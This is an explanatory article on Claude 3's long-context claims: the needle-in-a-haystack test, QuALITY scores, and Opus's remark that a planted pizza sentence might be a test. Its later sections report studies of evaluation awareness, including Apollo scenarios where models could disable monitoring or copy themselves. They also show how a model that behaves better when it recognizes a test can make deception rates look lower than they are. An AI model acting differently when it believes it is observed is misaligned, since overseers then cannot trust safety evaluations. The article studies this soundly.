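# Claude 3's 200K-context recall claims: the needle-in-a-haystack test and QuALITY

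## What are the needle test and QuALITY, and why was recall in doubt before Claude 3?

In March 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that its new language model, Claude 3 Opus, could find a planted sentence in up to 200,000 tokens of text almost every time. It also reported that Opus came close to human accuracy on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test.

Both claims come from Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe it and report its test results. This one covers three models, which from largest to smallest are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Anthropic had reason to focus on long texts because in November 2023 an outside tester hid a sentence in a long document and found that the company's previous model, Claude 2.1, usually failed to return it.

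### Tokens and context windows

A language model reads text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its context window is the most tokens it can take in at once, including instructions, the question, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic explains in the card that Claude sees only what is in its window and cannot recall an earlier conversation unless the user pastes it back in.

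*Introducing Claude 2.1* (Anthropic, 2023) equated 200,000 tokens with roughly 150,000 words, or more than 500 pages, which is enough for the *Odyssey* or a company's full stock-market filing. It was the largest context window available at the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro brought a window of a million tokens in early 2024, and in July 2025 *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) described windows in the millions as common.

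The size of a context window limits how much text a model can take in, but it does not tell us how reliably the model uses that text. In 2023, the evidence on reliability was discouraging.

### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) paired each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They added 9, 19 or 29 passages that a search system had ranked as relevant but that did not contain the answer. They then gave the model all the passages and asked it the question. Between runs, they changed only the position of the passage containing the answer. A model that uses its input well should score about the same wherever that passage appears.

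The models did not. With 20 passages, Liu and colleagues measured the following accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and for Claude-1.3, an early Anthropic model:

| What the model received | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the 1st of 20 passages | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| Answer in the 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| Answer in the 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Answer in the 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
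| Answer in the 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Only the answering passage | 88.3% | 76.1% |

The scores form a U-shaped curve when plotted against the answer's position, high at the start, low in the middle and higher again at the end. GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages, when it had to rely on its training. Claude-1.3's curve was much shallower, with about four points between its best and worst positions, but its scores were also lower at most positions.

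Inputs with twenty passages averaged about 2,900 tokens, well within GPT-3.5-Turbo's limit of about 4,000, so the loss in the middle did not come from an overfull window. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 also had versions with extended windows (16,000 and 100,000 tokens, respectively), which scored nearly the same as the standard versions on inputs that fit both.

A second experiment required no comprehension. The model received a list of paired random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, even with 300 pairs, or about 15,000 tokens. The 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. Its score rose to 100% when the researchers stated the requested identifier before the list as well as after it, probably because models of this type process text from start to finish and would otherwise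 process the whole list before reaching the identifier they had to match. The same change had little effect on the question-answering task. Claude-1.3 found the exact string nearly every time in the identifier test, but it answered fewer than 60% of questions correctly when the passage containing the answer was somewhere in the middle of the input.

Later models' performance still depended on a fact's position, but did not always follow a U-shaped curve. *HELMET* (2024), a study of how to evaluate long-context models, extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens and six depths. The models it tested generally did best with facts near the end of the input. On long inputs, many did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the very start.

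### Kamradt's needle test

Greg Kamradt, an AI practitioner, created the test that Anthropic later adopted, and published his results on social media and his code online. *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) places a random fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it. It repeats this with texts of different lengths and with the fact at different depths, from 0% at the start of the text to 100% at the end. The model's recall is the share of prompts on which it returns the fact.

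Kamradt made the haystack from essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mostly about start-ups, and cut it to the length he wanted. The needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is and told it to answer only from the supplied text. Nothing in the essays is relevant to the question, so a correct answer has to come from the needle. A separate copy of GPT-4 graded the answers.

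Kamradt tested GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's new model with a window of 128,000 tokens, on 8 November 2023. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show a grid of 15 lengths by 15 depths, or 225 combinations, with a second run for the longer texts. On 21 November, the day Anthropic announced Claude 2.1, he tested that model on a finer grid of 35 lengths, from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, by 35 depths, or 1,225 combinations. Twenty of the 35 depths fall in the first or last tenth of the text, so an average over the whole grid gives the two ends far more weight than their share of the text.

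GPT-4 Turbo's recall began to drop above 73,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, and the misses clustered at depths between 7% and 50%. The slides give that range as 10% to 50%. The model always found a needle at the start, at every context length. Some cells in the grid show 0% recall, and others show between 40% and 85%.

Claude 2.1 did worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reports that its first failures appeared at about 24,000 tokens and that its recall fell sharply above about 90,000. Recall stayed close to 100% only at the very top and bottom of the text. Its overall score was 27%, according to *The Needle In a Haystack Test* (Dhinakaran and Jolley, 2024).

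This was thin evidence by the standards of a controlled study. Kamradt used one needle and one author's essays, with one or two attempts per cell, and The Decoder noted that the early tests of GPT-4 Turbo were not statistically significant. Still, the Claude 2.1 result was too large to put down to chance, and Anthropic had already acknowledged a related weakness. Its *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* says that the company's first long-window models sometimes missed information in the middle of a text, and presents version 2.1 as an improvement.

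### Anthropic's reply: 27% to 98%

Anthropic responded in early December 2023 with a change to the prompt. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, continuing the text already there, so a developer can write the opening words of the answer and let the model carry on. Anthropic opened the answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Willison (2023) reported in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* that this raised the model's score from 27% to 98% on Anthropic's evaluation.

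Such a priming sentence works because the natural way to continue it is to copy a sentence from the text, and the needle is the only sentence there about things to enjoy in San Francisco. Without the priming sentence, the model can reply that the essays don't answer the question.

Anthropic said that Claude 2.1 had mostly found the needle but declined to rely on it. The company had trained the model on difficult tasks with real long documents to reduce false answers, which also made it tend not to answer when a document gives too little support. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes an example from the company, in which researchers inserted a line into a legal text declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day". Asked about the holiday, Claude 2.1 would not confirm it, because the line was unrelated to the surrounding text, but it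 answered when given the priming sentence.

Two further findings fit this account. At launch, Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 was three to four times less likely than its predecessor to wrongly conclude that a document supports a claim. That kind of caution would also hurt a model on a needle test. Dhinakaran and Jolley also report that results improved markedly when Anthropic replaced the out-of-place needle with a small detail from the essay. They attribute the rise to 98% to the new needle and the new prompt together, while Willison and The Decoder attribute it only to the sentence added to the prompt.

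This explanation is incomplete, because Claude 2.1's failures grew with text length and clustered away from the ends. If the needle being out of place were the whole problem, the model should also have failed to answer from it in a text of 1,000 tokens, or in the first line of a long one, which it did not. Perhaps a stray sentence seems weaker support when more unrelated text surrounds it. Or perhaps the model did lose track of some needles, and the priming sentence helped it find them. The jump to 98% is consistent with both possibilities. It does show that the model could access the needle in nearly every case, since a model cannot copy out a sentence it has no access to.

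Outside testers Dhinakaran and Jolley, of the evaluation-software company Arize, reproduced the effect but not its size. They replaced the sandwich with a random number that changed on every run and searched the answers for that number, so a wordy reply could not lower the score. Adding the priming sentence cut Claude 2.1's misses from 165 needles to 74, but the testers could not reach 98%.

A low score on a needle test can therefore mean that the model failed to find the sentence or that it declined to answer from it. Kamradt's grid did not separate these two causes. Priming the model largely removes the second, but it also reveals that there is something to find. Every haystack in such a test contains a needle, so the score doesn't measure how a primed model behaves when the document holds no answer, a case where Claude 2.1's caution would be useful. Dhinakaran and Jolley did test unanswerable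 cases separately, but the headline figures from Kamradt and Anthropic include none.

Other models were also sensitive to the prompt. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) found this in needle tests on nine models with windows from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic had recommended a similar method in September 2023, before Kamradt's test. *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) found that asking the model to extract relevant quotations before answering could improve recall. According to Willison's *Long context prompting tips* (2024), Anthropic's documentation still recommended asking for direct quotations first in August 2024, along with putting long documents at the top of the prompt.

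### How QuALITY was built

A needle test requires almost no comprehension, because the question practically repeats the needle. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), short for "Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!", aims to test comprehension with questions that a reader cannot answer by skimming or searching for a phrase.

QuALITY uses 381 English texts: 285 stories from Project Gutenberg (mostly science fiction), 66 articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 30 other pieces of non-fiction. The average text has 5,159 tokens and the longest has 7,759. Most models of 2021 could not process texts that long, but the average text would fill less than 3% of a 200,000-token window.

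The researchers hired 22 freelancers to write the questions, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers covered each text, and each read it in full before writing ten questions with four answer options. Question writers for earlier datasets had often worked from summaries or excerpts.

Two groups of readers then checked the questions. One group read the text without a time limit, answered the questions and marked any that were ambiguous or unanswerable; 6,737 of 7,620 questions passed. In the other group, five people saw each question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. If most of them got it wrong, the question went into a HARD subset and counted towards a bonus for its writer. Just under half of the final questions, 3,360, are in this subset.

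The human score comes from a smaller set of 367 questions on 20 of the texts, answered by three new readers. Pang and colleagues took the majority vote for each question. The vote was right 93.5% of the time overall, with 89.1% on HARD questions and 97.0% on the rest. Because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, the score is probably a little higher than one careful reader would get.

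The best model of 2021, DeBERTaV3-large, reached 55.4% accuracy. It couldn't take in the whole texts, so it worked from about 300 words of sentences that a retrieval program had picked as relevant to the question. Models that took in most or all of the text scored under 40%. When the researchers used the correct answer to pick the excerpts, accuracy rose to 78.3% on their development set, still some 15 points below the human readers.

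Pang and colleagues' conclusion that the questions require reasoning over the full passage is stronger than their data support. A weak model would leave a performance gap even with perfect excerpts, and the untimed readers judged that only 26.1% of the HARD questions and 21.7% of the others needed a third or more of the passage. Most often, they judged a long paragraph or two to be enough.

The researchers also ran the models on the questions and options without the text. Random guessing among four options yields 25%, but the best model scored 43.3%, presumably because some wrong options are obviously implausible. Excerpts from the text added only 12.1 points.

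## How did Anthropic run the two tests, and what did Claude 3 score?

Both tests appear in section 5.8 of the model card, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). The section also plots Haiku's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on inputs of up to a million tokens. All three models could accept inputs that long, although Anthropic offered only 200,000 tokens in production at launch. The needle test measures more directly whether a model can find one particular fact, which loss cannot show because it is an average over many tokens.

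### The expanded needle test

Anthropic kept Kamradt's basic design but changed the needles, the haystack and the number of attempts. It still used the kind of priming sentence it had introduced for Claude 2.1.

Kamradt used the same sentence about a sandwich throughout, so his results could partly reflect how a model handles that one sentence. Anthropic chose at random from 30 needle-question pairs for each prompt, so an unusually easy or awkward needle affects only about one prompt in 30. Varying the needle also protects against memorization, since later models may learn a well-known needle from online discussions of the test. This was hardly a concern for Claude 3, whose public web data ended in August 2023, three months before Kamradt's test.

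Anthropic used Paul Graham's essays, the original haystack, for half of the prompts and a crowdsourced collection of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents for the other half. The essays have one author and a narrow range of subjects, so a good score on them might not carry over to the contracts and company filings that people want to put into a long context window. The card gives no separate scores for the two haystacks, so readers cannot check whether recall differed between them.

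For each combination of length and depth, Anthropic ran 20 prompts, ten per haystack, and resampled the background articles each time. Kamradt had made only one or two attempts per combination, so chance could strongly affect each result. With 20 attempts, a single miss lowers the score by five percentage points. This is still a small sample, because a model with a true recall of 86% would find all 20 needles about one time in 20. The averages over many combinations are therefore much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

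Finally, Anthropic added the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:" to the prompt, which it says improves recall by reducing refusals. Refusals had lowered Claude 2.1's recall. The card has no scores for Claude 3 without the added words, so we don't know how much they improved Opus's recall.

With a priming sentence in the prompt, Claude 2.1 scored 94.5% on the expanded test, so it would be misleading to compare Opus's score with the 27% that Claude 2.1 got in Kamradt's November 2023 test. Most of the improvement on that poor result came from changing the prompt, before Claude 3 existed.

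The description of the test omits several details, most importantly how Anthropic graded the answers. The grading method matters because a primed answer starts by quoting a sentence. A program that searches for the needle's key words would accept an answer that quotes the needle and then declines to rely on it, but a stricter grader might not. The description also leaves out the number of lengths and depths, the full list of needles, and the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. It mentions no prompts without a needle. Another laboratory could build a similar test but could not repeat Anthropic's exactly.

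### Recall scores

Anthropic reports the following average recall:

| Model | All lengths | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Across all context lengths, Opus missed 0.6% of needles and Claude 2.1 missed 5.5%, about nine times as many. At 200,000 tokens, Opus missed 1.7% and Claude 2.1 missed 7.3%, a little over four times as many.

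Anthropic's text describes the results somewhat more favorably than its table supports. It says Opus stands out for "consistently achieving over 99% recall in documents of up to 200K tokens". This is true of the average over all lengths, 99.4%, which includes many shorter texts. At 200,000 tokens recall was 98.3%, so Opus missed needles almost three times as often at full length as it did on average. Anthropic gives the 98.3% figure later in the section. AIwire (2024) repeated the higher figure in its launch-day report, which described recall as "surpassing 99% accuracy".

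Anthropic also writes that retrieval improved significantly as the number of parameters grew, from Haiku to Opus. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and their number is the usual measure of its size. Opus, the largest model, did score highest, but Haiku, the smallest, scored half a point higher than Sonnet in both columns. The card's plot of recall by length had the wrong colors for Sonnet and Haiku until Anthropic corrected it in June 2024, so readers who relied on it could easily have missed this.

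Haiku's lead at 200,000 tokens may well be due to chance. If Anthropic used 35 depths, as Kamradt did, each model would have received 700 prompts at that length, and a score near 92% would have a margin of error of about two points either way. Sonnet, Haiku and Claude 2.1 would then be practically tied. Opus's score would correspond to 12 misses, with a plausible range of about 97% to 99%. With fewer depths, all of these margins would be wider.

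The two smaller Claude 3 models scored slightly below Claude 2.1 at 200,000 tokens, Haiku by 0.8 points and Sonnet by 1.3, so only Opus improved on Claude 2.1 at that length. Anthropic's model card fairly describes the smaller models as beating Claude 2.1 on texts shorter than 100,000 tokens and roughly matching it on longer ones.

### What the recall figure means for a task with many facts

A recall of 98.3% is about one miss in 59. For someone with a single question this is a small risk, but many uses of a long document depend on more than one fact. Suppose a lawyer needs ten facts from a file of 200,000 tokens and asks for each one separately. If the model finds each fact with probability *p*, and a miss on one fact makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely, then the probability of finding all *n* facts is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. The recall figures at 200,000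 tokens then give the following results:

| Model | One fact | All of 10 facts | All of 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 84% | 42% |
| Claude 2.1 | 92.7% | 47% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.9% | 43% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.4% | 41% | 1% |

Opus would return all the facts in a set of ten about five times out of six, but all the facts in a set of 50 less than half the time. The other models would usually miss at least one of the ten. Opus's lead of six or seven points on a single fact therefore matters much more in practice than it seems.

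The assumption that misses are independent may be wrong, because they could cluster at certain depths or on certain kinds of fact. Each of the 30 needles accounts for about 3.3% of the prompts, so a single needle that Opus missed half the time could account for the whole 1.7% miss rate. Anthropic does not break the results down by needle, so this can't be ruled out.

If misses do cluster, the lawyer would get a complete set of facts more often, but when Opus did miss something, it would more often miss several facts at once. If Opus has a 98.3% chance of finding each fact, the probability that it finds all ten is between 83% and 98.3%, whether or not the misses are independent. For 50 facts, the range is 15% to 98.3%. All of these figures apply only if the lawyer's facts are as easy to recognize as a planted needle.

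### QuALITY scores

For QuALITY, Anthropic tested its models both with no worked example in the prompt (0-shot) and with one (1-shot):

| Model | 1-shot | 0-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Claude 2.0 | 84.3% | 80.5% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 79.3% | 78.7% |

Opus's better score is three points below the human score of 93.5%. The human score comes from only 367 questions, so it has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, and "close to human accuracy" is a reasonable description.

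Anthropic again claims more in the text than the table supports, writing that Sonnet and Haiku "consistently outperformed the earlier Claude models across the tested settings". Sonnet did, but with one worked example its lead over Claude 2.1 was only 0.4 points. Haiku scored 1.1 to 5.3 points below Claude 2.1 and Claude 2.0 in both settings, and beat only Claude Instant 1.2, an older small model.

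Two other statements in the card need correcting. Anthropic cites the best model's 2021 score of 55.4% as a sign that current models still struggle with long documents, but all six models in its own table score above 78%. The table's caption describes the texts as short stories of up to roughly 10,000 words. Pang and colleagues set a maximum of 6,000 words and shortened about 40% of the Project Gutenberg texts to fit it.

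Anthropic does not say which part of QuALITY it used. Pang and colleagues published the answers for the training and development sets but kept the test answers private, so developers must submit predictions to a leaderboard to get a test score. If Anthropic used the development set, the questions and answers were online before Claude 3's training data cutoff. Anthropic doesn't mention a check for this overlap in its section on QuALITY.

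Anthropic also reports no separate score for the HARD subset, the half of the questions that best separates careful reading from skimming. If Opus matched the human readers' 97.0% on the easier questions, its overall 90.5% would imply about 84% on the HARD ones, five points below the human score there. Anthropic reports no run without the texts either, so we can't tell how many questions Opus could have answered from the options alone.

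Sampling adds a little more uncertainty, because Anthropic ran QuALITY at a temperature of 1, where answers can differ from run to run. Anthropic found very high variance at this setting on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and averaged ten runs. It does not say whether it repeated QuALITY.

### What QuALITY shows about a 200,000-token window

QuALITY tests comprehension, which the needle test leaves out. When two of QuALITY's authors classified 500 randomly chosen questions, about a third asked for the best description of something, 31% asked for a reason and 28% called for interpretation. Pang and colleagues report that a program that always picks the option with the most words in common with the text gets 26.6%, barely better than guessing. Opus's 90.5% is good evidence that it could understand a story or a magazine article.

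The QuALITY scores don't show how well Claude 3 uses a long context window, because the longest text takes up only 3.9% of 200,000 tokens. Even if Anthropic's worked example included a second complete text, a typical prompt would be only about 10,000 tokens long, so a model with a 16,000-token window could take the same test without losing any of the text. About 38 average texts would fit into Claude 3's window together. Anthropic could have hidden the relevant story among 37 others and asked the same questions, but the model card doesn't describe such a test.

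Many of the questions don't require the whole text, even though it is short. The readers who checked them judged that only about a quarter needed a third or more of it. This estimate is rough because the readers often disagreed. Their median agreement on this point was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An, Gong and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *L-Eval* when they adapted QuALITY for a collection of long-context tests. They corrected or removed faulty questions and kept 202. They found that a model could answer most QuALITY questions from extracted paragraphs, and they added questions that depend on the whole document, such as who speaks the longest piece of dialogue.

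Their experiments support the same conclusion. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 61.4% with the full texts, and 58.9% or 59.4% when a search program first selected the most relevant parts, a difference of only four or five questions. However, the selections could run to about 4,000 tokens, more than half of an average text in this set, so the experiment does not show that a paragraph or two would have been enough.

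There is some evidence on the other side. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o different amounts of text from each QuALITY document. Accuracy rose steadily with more text and was highest with the full document, at 91.2% on the development set. The questions may still not depend on the entire text, because a search program sometimes misses the one paragraph that matters, while the full document always contains it. QuALITY's texts end at about 8,000 tokens, so the experiment doesn't test longer contexts.

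*ATLAS* (2026) ran a set of long-context tests on 26 models and found that their ranking changed between 128,000 and one million tokens. It recommends that public comparisons state the lengths tested. By this standard, Claude 3's QuALITY scores should be reported as results at about 5,000 tokens, although Anthropic presents them under the heading "Long Context Performance".

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published in June 2024, repeats the needle test but gives no QuALITY score. Researchers have since used QuALITY for other purposes. Laitenberger and colleagues used it to compare methods of selecting text for a model, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) used its 115 development texts to study whether small sets of added parameters can store the content of documents. Developers now have long-context tests that fill much more of the window than QuALITY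 does. According to Agentpedia, the results that Anthropic published for its Mythos 5 model in 2026 include scores at 256,000 and a million tokens on GraphWalks, a test in which a model traces links through a network written out in the prompt.

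## What does the pizza-topping remark show?

Anthropic printed one of Opus's answers in full below its recall scores. The needle in that prompt was a claim, attributed to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association", that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese are the most delicious pizza topping combination. When asked about pizza toppings, Opus continued the priming sentence by quoting the needle, as the test requires. It then wrote that the sentence seemed out of place among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love, and that it suspected the "fact" was "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". It ended by saying that the documents contained nothing else about pizza toppings.

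Anthropic wrote that Opus identified the synthetic nature of the task "in certain instances" but gave no rate, though it probably had hundreds of answers it could have counted. Similar remarks may have appeared in a few of them or in a third. Anthropic also chose which answer to print, so the example is probably one of the more striking ones.

### Albert's post and the reactions

Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at Anthropic, posted the answer on X on 4 March 2024, the day the company released Claude 3, and VentureBeat reproduced his post. Albert had never seen a language model do this before. He said the model's "meta-awareness" was very cool to see and that the industry needed to move from artificial tests to more realistic ones.

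Albert's account went further than Opus's answer. He wrote that Opus recognized that this "had to be an artificial test constructed by us", but Opus had offered a joke and a test as two possibilities and had not said who might be responsible for either.

Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic's Claude 3 causes stir by seeming to realize when it was being tested* (2024) quotes a reply from Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face: "That's fairly terrifying, no?" She argued that a system able to tell when a human is manipulating it could foreseeably go on to decide whether to obey.

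Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at Nvidia, thought people were reading too much into the answer, according to Marques's *Artificial intelligence Claude 3 recognizes that it is being tested*. Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute called the talk of self-reflection "largely overblown" in Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*.

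### An odd sentence

The simplest explanation is that the model detected a sentence that did not fit, which the needle test makes easy. A claim about goat cheese has almost nothing in common with essays on startups, and a language model learns by predicting how a text continues, so it should be sensitive to a sentence that the preceding text made unlikely. Russell expected language models to become good at spotting out-of-context text because the task is "a clean well-specified problem" that doesn't depend on recalling facts accurately.

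Claude 2.1 may have been less likely to answer because its test sentence was also out of place. If so, Opus was not the first Claude model to be sensitive to misplaced sentences, but it responded differently by giving the answer with a warning. This is more useful to a reader, who gets both the claim and a reason to doubt it.

### Knowledge of needle tests

VentureBeat suggested that Opus could have learned about needle tests from its training data. That data is unlikely to have included Kamradt's test, because Claude 3's public web data ended in August 2023, before the test took place.

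But similar tests were already public. In May 2023, Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* described loading all of *The Great Gatsby* into an earlier Claude model, with one line changed so that Mr. Carraway was a software engineer at Anthropic, and asking the model to spot the difference. Liu and colleagues published their experiments on hidden answers that July.

The August cutoff also applies only to the public web data. Anthropic gives no end date for the other data it used to train Claude 3, which included non-public data from third parties, data from paid contractors and data it generated itself. By December 2023 the company was studying why Claude 2.1 failed Kamradt's test, so it had a reason to include similar examples in later training, though there is no public evidence that it did.

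The wording of Opus's answer counts slightly against this explanation, because it includes nothing about needles or language models. Teachers and survey designers test whether people are "paying attention", and a model could have learned the idea from ordinary writing about teaching or surveys.

### Human phrasing

Russell told Live Science that asking whether something is a test is "exactly the kind of thing a person would say", and that a model trained to produce human-like text would therefore say it too. Fan pointed to a later stage of training, in which people write example answers for the model to imitate or rank the answers it gives. According to Marques, Fan argued that these workers are in effect playing the part of an AI, and that they shape the answers towards what they find acceptable or interesting. A model trained on their choices would then sound self-aware.

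Imitation explains the remark's wording well, but its timing less well. A remark about being tested would make no sense in most answers, and Opus made it about a sentence that someone had planted. Russell acknowledged that it was "neat" for the remark to come in the right context. Imitation can therefore explain the answer only if Opus also detected, in some way, that the sentence was odd.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because real documents also contain stray text, such as a joke in a footnote or a paragraph pasted in by mistake. If Opus responded to any stray text by suggesting a test, it would still be right every time in an experiment where every haystack contains a planted sentence.

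### Self-awareness

The boldest reading is that Opus has some awareness of itself and its situation. *Claude doesn't want to die*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on launch day, treated the answer as a possible case of "situational awareness", meaning that a model understands what it is and what is happening to it. The post also acknowledged that Claude might only be playing the part of a language model, as it would any other character, and noted reports that the older ChatGPT-3.5 made similar remarks when prompted.

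Russell's objection was based on the mirror test, in which an animal passes if it sees a mark on its reflection and touches the same spot on its own body. A robot that had watched an orangutan do this could pass by copying it, without recognizing the reflection as its own. He argued that passing is convincing only if it is spontaneous. Opus's remark was spontaneous in the sense that nobody had asked about tests. But Opus had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many remarks by people who suspected a trick, so its remark does not meet Russell's condition.

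### What the transcript can tell apart

The answer is good evidence that Opus detected the mismatch, because it correctly described the subjects of the surrounding documents and explained why the needle did not belong. But the same words could have come from a model that had read about needle tests, one that was imitating a suspicious person, or one that was aware of itself, so the answer isn't evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

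Anthropic could have used its existing test to count how often the remark followed each pairing of needle and haystack. If the remark depended on how out of place the needle was, it should have been rarer when the needle resembled the surrounding text. Haystacks with a naturally stray sentence and no needle would have shown how often Opus wrongly said that a sentence had been inserted.

Much of the public discussion treated three different claims as one. The first, that the text was odd, is true, and it appears in Opus's answer with reasons. The second, that this was a test, is also true, but it appears only as a suspicion, alongside the possibility of a joke. The third, that the model has a self that knows it is being tested, is a much larger claim, and the transcript contains almost no evidence for it. The word "I" adds no evidence, since chatbots use it in all kinds of answers.

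### Why noticing matters more in a test of conduct

Mitchell's worry applies to any model that treats some inputs as tests and behaves differently on them, even if the model has no self.

Opus's suspicion that it was being tested matters little for its recall score. Suspicion alone cannot produce a correct answer. It could lower the score if the model declined to answer or failed on purpose, but Opus's recall was too high for that to have happened often.

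A test of conduct is different, because the tester wants to know how the model behaves when it takes the situation to be real. Suppose a model deceives users in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes four tests out of five, it will deceive in only 2% of trials. The model can behave well, but the result badly understates how often it will deceive people in ordinary use.

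The error can also go in the opposite direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has worked out that nobody will be harmed.

### From an anecdote to a measurement

Li and colleagues describe the pizza answer as the first, anecdotal sign of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to notice that it is being tested. A year after Albert's post, Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* (2025) measured this awareness. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, gave the model tasks that let it search through files. In some, it took a ten-question test and came across a document saying that if it did too well, its developers would remove some of its knowledge. In others, it found that its goal conflicted with that of its developers or users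 and had a chance to disable monitoring or copy itself to another server.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 writes out its reasoning before acting. Apollo Research had a second model search that reasoning for statements that the situation was a test, and found them in up to 33% of runs in one version of the ten-question task. Models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned being tested in at most 1% of runs. Apollo treats such counts as a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. It presented the work as preliminary.

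Sonnet 3.7's understanding was also incomplete. In the tasks that gave the model a chance to disable monitoring or copy itself, Apollo found no case where the model's reasoning identified the specific behavior being tested. The model often mistook the planted document for a test of whether it would follow its instructions.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues instead asked models directly. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and had nine leading models judge which were which. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models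 that carry out tasks with tools.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety assessment, according to Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*. It did so especially when the scenario was unusual, just as the out-of-place pizza sentence had made Opus suspicious. In a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, Sonnet 4.5 told the testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

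Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic, Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute found the model better than its predecessors at recognizing tests. It seemed to behave better when it recognized one. Nolan writes that Apollo could not rule out test recognition as a partial explanation for the model's low rate of deception. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

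In 2026, Li and colleagues, including two researchers from the UK institute, repeated the direct approach with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.83 from 2025 because the transcripts and questions differ.

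The study also found that such scores depend on details of the method. Needham and colleagues had put the same five questions to every model. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five for each model from a list of 20, and found that a fixed set could lower a model's score by as much as 0.08. The choice of real-use transcripts could also change the ranking, because models of every family tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

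Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures whether it can recognize a test. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what the model would notice unprompted. They did not measure how often models raise the question themselves, as Opus did in March 2024, and they consider methods for measuring this immature.

Recognizing a test also does not prove that a model acts on it. The best evidence on whether models do so comes from experiments that altered internal signals associated with test awareness and found that safety-relevant behavior changed. Li and colleagues cite several groups that ran such experiments, including Anthropic in its 2025 and 2026 reports. Outside researchers cannot run them on closed models like Claude, because they require access to the model's internal workings.

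## Does finding one sentence show that a model can use 200,000 tokens?

Opus flagged the pizza sentence as out of place, and Albert took this as a reason to move to more realistic tests. Critics of needle tests object that the needle stands out from its surroundings, that the question often repeats the needle's wording, and that one fact is enough to answer, so the model never has to combine information. They also object that good models now score so close to 100% that the test cannot rank them.

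### The needle stands out

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues argue in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) that a needle is easier to retrieve when it has nothing to do with the text around it. If so, a model's recall of a planted sentence overstates how well it would find one clause in a contract full of similar clauses.

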